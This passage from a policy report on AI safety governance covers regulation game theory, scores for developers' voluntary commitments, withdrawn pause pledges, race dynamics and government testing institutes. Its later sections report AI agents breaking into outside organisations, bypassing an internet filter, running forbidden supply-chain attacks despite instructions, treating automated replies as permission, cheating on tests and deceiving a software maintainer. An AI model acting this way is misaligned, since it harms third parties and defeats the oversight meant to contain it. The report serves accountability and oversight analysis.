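Sector rules can also change what a developer does before the deployer ever receives the model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with game theory. Their model has two players: a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a field such as medicine. They move in a fixed order:

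1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The generalist pays for some amount of safety and performance.
3. The specialist pays to add more of either and sells the product.
4. The two companies split the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

In the paper's simplest case, revenue equals safety plus performance, and two companies split it equally. Each pays the square of the safety it adds plus the square of the performance it adds. A company that adds *x* units of safety therefore receives *x*/2 in revenue and pays *x*². Each company's profit is highest at *x* = 0.25, so without regulation the final product has a safety level of 0.5.

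Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The generalist can now skip safety work entirely, knowing that the specialist has to reach 0.4 alone. It saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue. If the generalist had done this without the rule, the specialist would have stopped at 0.25, and the generalist would have lost 0.125 in revenue, more than it saved.

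Rules on both companies can have the opposite effect. Each company normally spends too little on safety because it bears the full cost of its work and gets half the benefit. If the law makes both spend more, each can count on the other's contribution. The formulas give these results:

| Rule | Safety added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
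| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire if costs are quadratic, as they are here, and if each company would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A rule on the generalist alone never backfires in their model. The mutual benefit also requires that safety and performance do not make each other too much cheaper to provide. A rule can also be so strict that the companies abandon the product.

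The proofs depend on several simplifications. Safety is a single number, and the regulator can measure it and punish every shortfall. There is one company of each kind, so no rival generalist can win customers with a safer model. The specialist can add safety but never remove it, although further training can weaken a real model's safeguards. Nobody has yet shown the effect in an actual industry.

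The most important assumption for policy is that customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would invest in it without regulation, so a weak rule could not make things worse. The warning about weak rules therefore fits a sepsis alert, which hospitals want to be accurate, better than it fits dangers to people who never buy the product. A health regulator worried that its rule would backfire could set the minimum above what existing products achieve, or require the developer to meet a standard as well.

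## Do developers keep safety promises that no law compels?

A weak rule can make things worse only if companies would have done more without it. The case for leaving assurance to developers depends on the same assumption. Since 2023, developers have made enough public promises for outsiders to test it.

A promise can be judged by whether it was specific enough to break, whether the company kept it, and whether it was still in place once keeping it became expensive. A promise to take security seriously is so vague that a company can hardly break it, but anyone can check within a day whether a company has published its test results alongside a new model. xAI failed a check of this kind in 2025 when it released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's abilities and risks), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results (Stelling, Murray and colleagues,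 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), protect model weights from theft, share information about risks and help people recognise AI-generated content.

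In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator they found enough evidence for. Two researchers scored all items independently and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

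The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. But the eight companies that did make them still averaged 84%, which is higher than the whole group's average on any other commitment. Every company also reported what its models could do, which helps with marketing as well as safety.

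Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports.) They also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had an arrangement to share non-public information with the US government.

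A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and have good reason not to describe how, so the score for weight security probably understates what companies do. But Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each security indicator, so some disclosure must be possible.

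The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment didn't specify what protecting children would involve, so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

The study can't show that the promises changed anything, either. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. A company that would have red-teamed its models anyway gets the same point as one that started because of its promise. The commitments also included little that would have delayed a product, so high scores are almost no evidence of how companies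 behave when keeping a promise would hurt their business.

### What companies promised after Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. The promise was specific and easy to check, but eight of the 20 signatories had not kept it. Stelling and colleagues name six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of published frameworks more than doubled in 2025, so most of the 12 appeared only that year.

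Publishing a framework satisfies the Seoul promise, but the framework may commit the company to very little. Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible for doing so. One or two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them. A framework scored higher if it used "we will" rather than "we may consider".

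Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere had the lowest score, 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure how closely the companies' written policies match an ideal drawn from industries with decades of practice, not how many promises the companies kept. The researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a new field. Because they read only the frameworks, they gave full credit for promises a company might ignore and didn't count good work it hadn't promised to do.

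But the companies could have scored much higher by copying one another. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%. The gap is widest on governance, where the combined framework would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so developers can't blame immature science for leaving them out. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The combined framework would score only 39% on measuring risk, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

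Many of the promises are also too loose to break. In its framework, xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". If xAI left a dangerous system running, it could say that the risks were justifiable or that it had only said "may". None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though this would have helped the public find out whether the companies were keeping their other promises.

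SaferAI had a possible conflict of interest in one case, because it had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The study discloses SaferAI's involvement and publishes the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether G42's was justified.

### The AI Safety Index and whether the scorers agree

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in its July edition on 37 indicators, which include safety benchmarks, whistleblower protection and military work as well as written promises such as safety frameworks. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, partly through a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

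Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.03 points lower than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), too small a difference to treat as a real decline.

The institute campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself, which release their weights for anyone to download and let customers add the safety controls they need. This might explain some low marks, but not why Mistral had no framework two years after promising one.

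Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have scores from all three studies, while xAI has scores from two:

| Developer | Evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of written framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety practice overall, where an A is 4.0 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the last two columns) | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
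| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

The scorers agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead, but disagree about Google and Meta. The two companies score almost the same on their written frameworks, while Google is well ahead on the index. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to what each study counts. Meta's framework describes the dangers it is meant to prevent in more detail, and Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The index also gives credit for research and testing.

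Some of the agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it looks. For its section on frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used indicators and some evidence from SaferAI, though its own panel gave the grades. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a C or were split. All three studies depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so they might all miss a broken promise that a company hid well.

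### Pledges to pause

Stopping development is the most expensive thing a developer can promise to do. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped this pledge. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, and that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But a company without such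 a lead is probably under the most pressure to cut corners, so the pledge no longer applies when it would matter most.

Anthropic can point to results from the earlier versions of its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for relevant models in May 2025 and that they proved feasible. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judge that version 3.0 is still more detailed than rivals' frameworks. It also includes outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Stelling and colleagues, who scored an earlier version, praise Anthropic for publicly explaining the change at length.

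As far as the public record shows, Anthropic withdrew its pledge rather than breaking it. It did so because it expected that the disadvantages of keeping it would be too great, and it was open about that reason. This is better than quietly ignoring a promise, but it is little comfort to anyone who was relying on the pledge. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

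OpenAI had already loosened its terms in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. The reasoning, similar to Anthropic's, is that holding back one model does less good once an equally dangerous one is on the market. The public would at least know when OpenAI used the exception, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions had been met.

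OpenAI announced a further revision of the framework in August 2026, which could make it stricter. The break-in at Hugging Face had exposed risks that arise during internal testing, and a policy built around releases could easily miss them. Outsiders would have to compare the new version with the old one clause by clause to tell whether it is stricter.

xAI changed its promises with less explanation. Its draft framework of February 2025 committed it to having outside testers attack its safeguards. The final version, published that August, said only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately also became something that xAI "may" do. The draft had contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. In between, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests were above the thresholds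 in the draft. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that xAI removed the thresholds for this reason, and a company can have good grounds to abandon a badly chosen number. But xAI gave no clear explanation, and the timing looks bad.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause and that Meta had weakened its own. So by the middle of 2026, four of the leading developers had softened or dropped a promise to stop, in some cases because of what competitors might do. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, goes further and says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The documents support a slightly weaker claim, that companies want to be free to decide when the time comes.

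### The pauses of 2026

Within months of these retreats, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most valuable work.

As a first step, OpenAI paused some of its internal work on GPT-6 Astra in early August, and it seems to have kept a promise by doing so. Its framework calls for more protection as a model approaches a threshold, and the company acted on its own test results before outsiders could have known about them. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, so it's hard to know whether it would have been as careful a month earlier.

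The two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August looks more like a response to exposure. Hugging Face had made the attack public on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By the time OpenAI announced the pause, customers, journalists and officials had reason to ask what it was doing about the problem.

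In September, OpenAI announced another, broader pause, covering all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reports differ on the reason. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it to agents' probing of US government websites over the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier.

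The difference matters for judging OpenAI's motives. The company may have stopped because of the episode on 20 September, a problem in its own training run that had apparently done little damage. It may instead, or also, have stopped because it had just told the public about the government websites, perhaps to limit criticism.

The most expensive decision was probably to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Internal tests are supposed to lead to decisions like this, and this model had not caused a public scandal. But OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by releasing a model with that weakness only weeks after its agents had made headlines for the same sort of behaviour. It's also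 unclear which promise OpenAI was keeping, because the public has no figure for how reliably a model must stay within its limits before the company will release it.

Anthropic's case is different because six months earlier it had given up its pledge to pause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, said that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments, in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. This step was narrower than OpenAI's in September, and it followed Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic therefore showed restraint without having specifically promised it, which weakens the inference that a company without a pledge will never stop. It also shows that the pledge is a poor guide to what Anthropic will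 do next.

Supporters of company assurance can take encouragement from these episodes, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks of work in a fierce race without any public authority ordering them to. But most of the restraint came after a model had attacked someone, and outsiders cannot check the length of any pause against a standard that the company had published beforehand. The companies themselves decided when to stop and when they had done enough to start again.

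The 2026 evidence is also no longer a pure test of voluntary promises, because companies may keep them partly to avoid a fine. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although lawyers can't yet say with confidence what would count as a violation.

### The evidence that would settle it

The best evidence that developers keep voluntary safety promises would come from cases that never became public. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model has reached a risk limit set in its safety framework and that the required safeguards aren't ready. No journalist or official knows, and a rival plans to release a similar model the following week. If the developer stops anyway, it has kept its promise despite pressure to compete and little risk of being caught.

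Some of the leading developers have probably had a model reach a written limit before the safeguards were ready, and their internal records would show what they did. An auditor could ask each company for a dated list of every such case, with the decision that followed and any change the company made to the limit around that time. The auditor would need to check the list against the original test results, since a company could leave out its worst cases.

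There would be a strong case for trusting developers' voluntary promises if they usually stopped at the limits they had set, even when nobody was watching, but very little if they usually carried on or rewrote the limits and paused only after an incident became public. The auditors hired under the White House accord could collect evidence of what developers do, but the accord does not require anyone to publish it.

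## Does competition undermine voluntary safety measures?

A developer that stops at its own safety limit may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that carries on. Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to competitors when they loosened their promises to pause. According to the race argument, competition can push developers to cut corners even when all of them would rather be careful. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites the philosopher Amanda Askell and others, who call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each believes it is better off defecting.

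### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers are racing to release a new kind of model. Each can test it fully or cut the testing short. The numbers below are invented:

- The winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing.
- If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.
- If only one cuts testing, it wins with probability 0.8, because it finishes sooner.
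- If the winner cut testing, an accident follows with probability 0.2 and costs each developer 60.

If both test, each expects half the prize, or 50. If both cut, each still expects 50 from the prize but loses an average of 12 (0.2 × 60) to accidents, leaving 38.

If only one developer cuts testing, it expects 80 from the prize and the other expects 20. The probability of an accident is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which gives each developer an expected loss of 9.6. The developer that cut testing therefore expects 80 − 9.6 = 70.4 overall, and the careful one expects 20 − 9.6 = 10.4.

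| A developer's expected payoff | Rival tests | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 50 | 10.4 |
| It cuts testing | 70.4 | 38 |

In both columns, a developer gets a higher payoff by cutting safety measures. So both developers cut, and each ends up with 38 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had cut. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the real companies. This can happen even if neither developer is reckless or badly informed. The payoffs leave out any harm to the public, which would make the result worse.

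### What a fine would change

Now suppose a public authority fines any developer that cuts testing. If the expected fine is above 20.4, a developer whose rival tests does better by testing too, because 70.4 minus the fine is less than 50. Mutual testing is then stable. Mutual cutting also remains stable until the expected fine exceeds 27.6, because a developer whose rival cuts testing gets 10.4 if it tests and 38 minus the fine if it doesn't. Above 27.6, testing is best whatever the rival does.

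Between the two thresholds, each developer will test its systems if it trusts the other to do the same. In that range, an outsider who could confirm that both were testing might achieve as much as a larger fine.

The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority detects the violation. If it detects half of violations, the actual fines must be 40.8 and 55.2. If it detects one in ten, they must be 204 and 276, which is more than the prize and possibly more than the company can pay. The strength of a rule therefore depends on detection. Legislators can raise a fine by changing a number, but to improve detection they need inspectors with access to the company's training runs. Fines can also be too small even when detection is certain. The $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 is tiny compared with the $81 billion that Anthropic raised by selling shares to the public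 in November 2026.

### Fuller models of the race

Real races usually have more than two competitors, with different levels of skill. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. It finds that extra teams and greater hostility between them can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a little less safety work could put it ahead. Telling rivals how capable a model is could therefore speed up a race, though telling them that its developer is testing it properly might slow the race down.

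The Anh Han and co-authors use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have worked well for others. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers decide whether to take safety precautions as the race goes on. Skipping them is faster, but at each step developers risk being found out. A later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that penalties for unsafe behaviour help where society would benefit from caution but developers don't choose it. In some short races, though, the benefits of speed outweigh the risk, and punishing everyone who takes that risk holds back useful innovation.

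A regulator may not know in advance which kind of race it faces. To get around this problem, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) suggests letting developers choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely. Only those who join and then break the agreement face sanctions, from their peers or from an institution. In the model, this leads to good outcomes for society in every short race the researchers considered.

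This supports pledges that developers are free to join but must keep once they join. Both developers in the invented example would want to sign such a pledge, since each prefers 50 to 38. Joining the White House accord is also voluntary, but there is no sanction for breaking it.

### What developers said and did in 2026

If the race argument is right, developers should favour a slowdown that binds everyone and avoid slowing down alone. Their public statements in 2026 largely fit the first prediction. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists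 of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. They are in a good position to know, but the explanation is also convenient for executives who could slow their own company's work, because it places the responsibility on their rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed embedded evaluators at every developer, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and finally an international agreement. The evaluators matter most for competition because they would let each company check whether the others were keeping their promises. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call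 the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

Meta has warned against even a month's delay. One such competitor can be enough to undo a voluntary slowdown. In the invented example, a careful developer gets only 10.4 against a rival that cuts testing. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei as writing that regulation would be the most effective method because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

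The prediction that nobody slows down alone fared worse. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called it substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research. That should recover some of the lost time, but the invented game would still not predict a voluntary delay.

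Part of the reason is that the game has a single race in which the winner takes everything. If the winner instead got 60 and the loser 40, a developer that cut testing against a careful rival would expect 46.4, less than the 50 it would get by testing. Mutual testing would then be stable without any fine. This version is closer to the AI industry, where several developers have large businesses at once. Developers also compete again with every new model, so if one cuts testing, its rivals may do the same next time.

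If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could grow quickly and the winner might take much more. The pressure to cut corners would then be greatest when the models were most dangerous. Amodei did not present Anthropic's delay as a substitute for law. He wrote in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

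### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Developers could try to reduce competitive pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but in the United States that might break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could put a joint pause in that category.

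A safety defence might fail even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the purpose of the Sherman Act. A developer that lost a private lawsuit could have to pay three times the plaintiff's losses.

The risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe a scheme in which one model's failure in a test for dangerous capabilities leads several developers to pause similar work. Felstead assesses its four versions roughly as follows:

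| Version | Antitrust risk | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Nobody |
| Developers agree to pause together | High | Those that sign |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real | Those that sign |
| A law requires developers to pause | Largely disappears | Every developer the law covers |

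For a private agreement to be effective, developers need firm commitments, notifications, checks and penalties so that they can trust one another. Each of these also helps to prove that the agreement exists, which makes it easier to prosecute.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the largest companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

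Outside experts seem only slightly more sympathetic. Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

In 2014, the US antitrust agencies told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this guidance as a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities. But similar guidance would not necessarily protect an agreement on release dates or the pace of development, and private plaintiffs could still sue. Antitrust law therefore doesn't excuse a developer that fails to test its own models or warn others about a flaw. It is a serious obstacle mainly to developers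 agreeing to slow down together to ease competitive pressure, which is a reason to prefer a statute.

### Whether safety can sell

Competition could also reward caution. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

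In the invented game, customers' preference for the careful developer would have to cancel most of the advantage of speed before mutual testing became stable without a fine. Without that preference, cutting testing gives an 80% chance of winning, and that chance would have to fall below about 57%. Below about 55%, testing is best whatever the rival does.

The evidence that it does is weak. Amodei is describing his own company's success, and Mowshowitz worries that applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. But Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* dates the essay to that Monday night, so investors may not have read it before trading closed.

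Business customers want reliable products. Observer notes that companies ask for stronger security and controls as they move AI from experiments into everyday work. But they have less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect other people.

### Rivals abroad

A national fine can also leave a foreign competitor free to cut testing. Suppose one of the two developers in the example is abroad and only the domestic one faces an expected fine above 27.6. The domestic developer tests and gets 10.4, while its rival cuts testing and gets 70.4. The chance of an accident falls only from 20% to 16%, and the foreign developer wins four races out of five.

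This is the strongest reason to worry about China, but it assumes that the two developers start even. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, so the United States could probably tolerate a rule that delays its companies by weeks more easily than one that delays them by a year. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. But Axios reports that Chinese models with freely available weights are closing the gap, and no government can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

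China requires some generative AI services to pass security assessments and register their algorithms, Observer notes, although its rules focus more on content control and social stability than American debates about frontier AI do. Chinese developers may therefore also face delays, but for different reasons.

An agreement between the US and Chinese governments would solve more of the problem, but neither welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei supports chip restrictions. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond to an accident but doesn't limit what either may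 build.

A country can still set conditions for foreign models sold in its market, as the EU does under the AI Act. But American inspectors could not enter a Chinese data centre to check a training run without the Chinese government's consent, so even a large fine would do little to deter a developer there from cutting its tests.

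## Can governments judge AI safety and keep their own commitments?

A fine for careless testing achieves little if inspectors can't recognise careless testing, or if the next government repeals the law behind it. Governments therefore face the same questions as developers about whether they can judge a frontier model and whether they keep their commitments when doing so becomes inconvenient. So far, they seem to be better at testing models than at keeping commitments.

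### What a safety institute does

A safety institute normally gets a model because the developer agrees to share it. The developer often removes or weakens the safeguards first, so testers can see what the model would do for someone who got past them. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as every major American lab, although Meta isn't among them. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

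Governments have one clear advantage as testers, which is access to classified information. A test of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon may need information that a company's own staff aren't allowed to see, and the agreements allow work in classified settings.

The UK's AISI publishes more than CAISI does. Its listed subjects for 2026 include hacking, biology, models' tendency to sabotage safety research, and the monitors that developers use to watch their own agents. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, which is a reason not to take benchmark scores at face value.

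After a bad test result, an institute can tell the developer, warn the rest of the government or publish its findings, but it can't stop the release. In its announcement, CAISI refers to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to fix what the testers found.

### What AISI found in Mythos and Astra

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, outsiders had to work out whether the model was really that dangerous or the company was advertising it. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that AISI was well placed to help, because it had given models the same hacking tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier ones.

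Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI thinks the attack would take a person 20 hours. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, a month later, a newer version finished the attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second simulation that the earlier version had not solved.

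AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, and couldn't say whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra matter more for deciding who should check the evidence, because they differ from OpenAI's. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra never attacked the systems around its task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to. AISI tested Astra before its public release and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. All the targets were simulated and out of bounds. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being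 told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify the limits.

The two sets of tests differed, so AISI's result doesn't prove that OpenAI's was wrong. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. But someone who had read only OpenAI's post would have thought Astra was less likely than Sol to attack without being asked. The public didn't see AISI's result until 28 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI announced the release.

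AISI underestimated the models in its next test. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and Sol succeeded in none.

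Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network also had automated protection but no human security team. These caveats limit how far the result applies to real companies, but they probably don't excuse the mistaken forecast, since Sol had the same chance and failed. AISI can measure a model it has access to but has more trouble predicting the next one, though developers' benchmarks go out of date just as quickly.

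### AISI's own accident

AISI has also lost control of models it was testing. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of its hacking evaluations took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

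Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It admits it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system built to monitor the evaluation as it ran. OpenAI had a similar gap in its monitoring. AISI's agents began to misbehave nine days after Hugging Face made its own break-in public.

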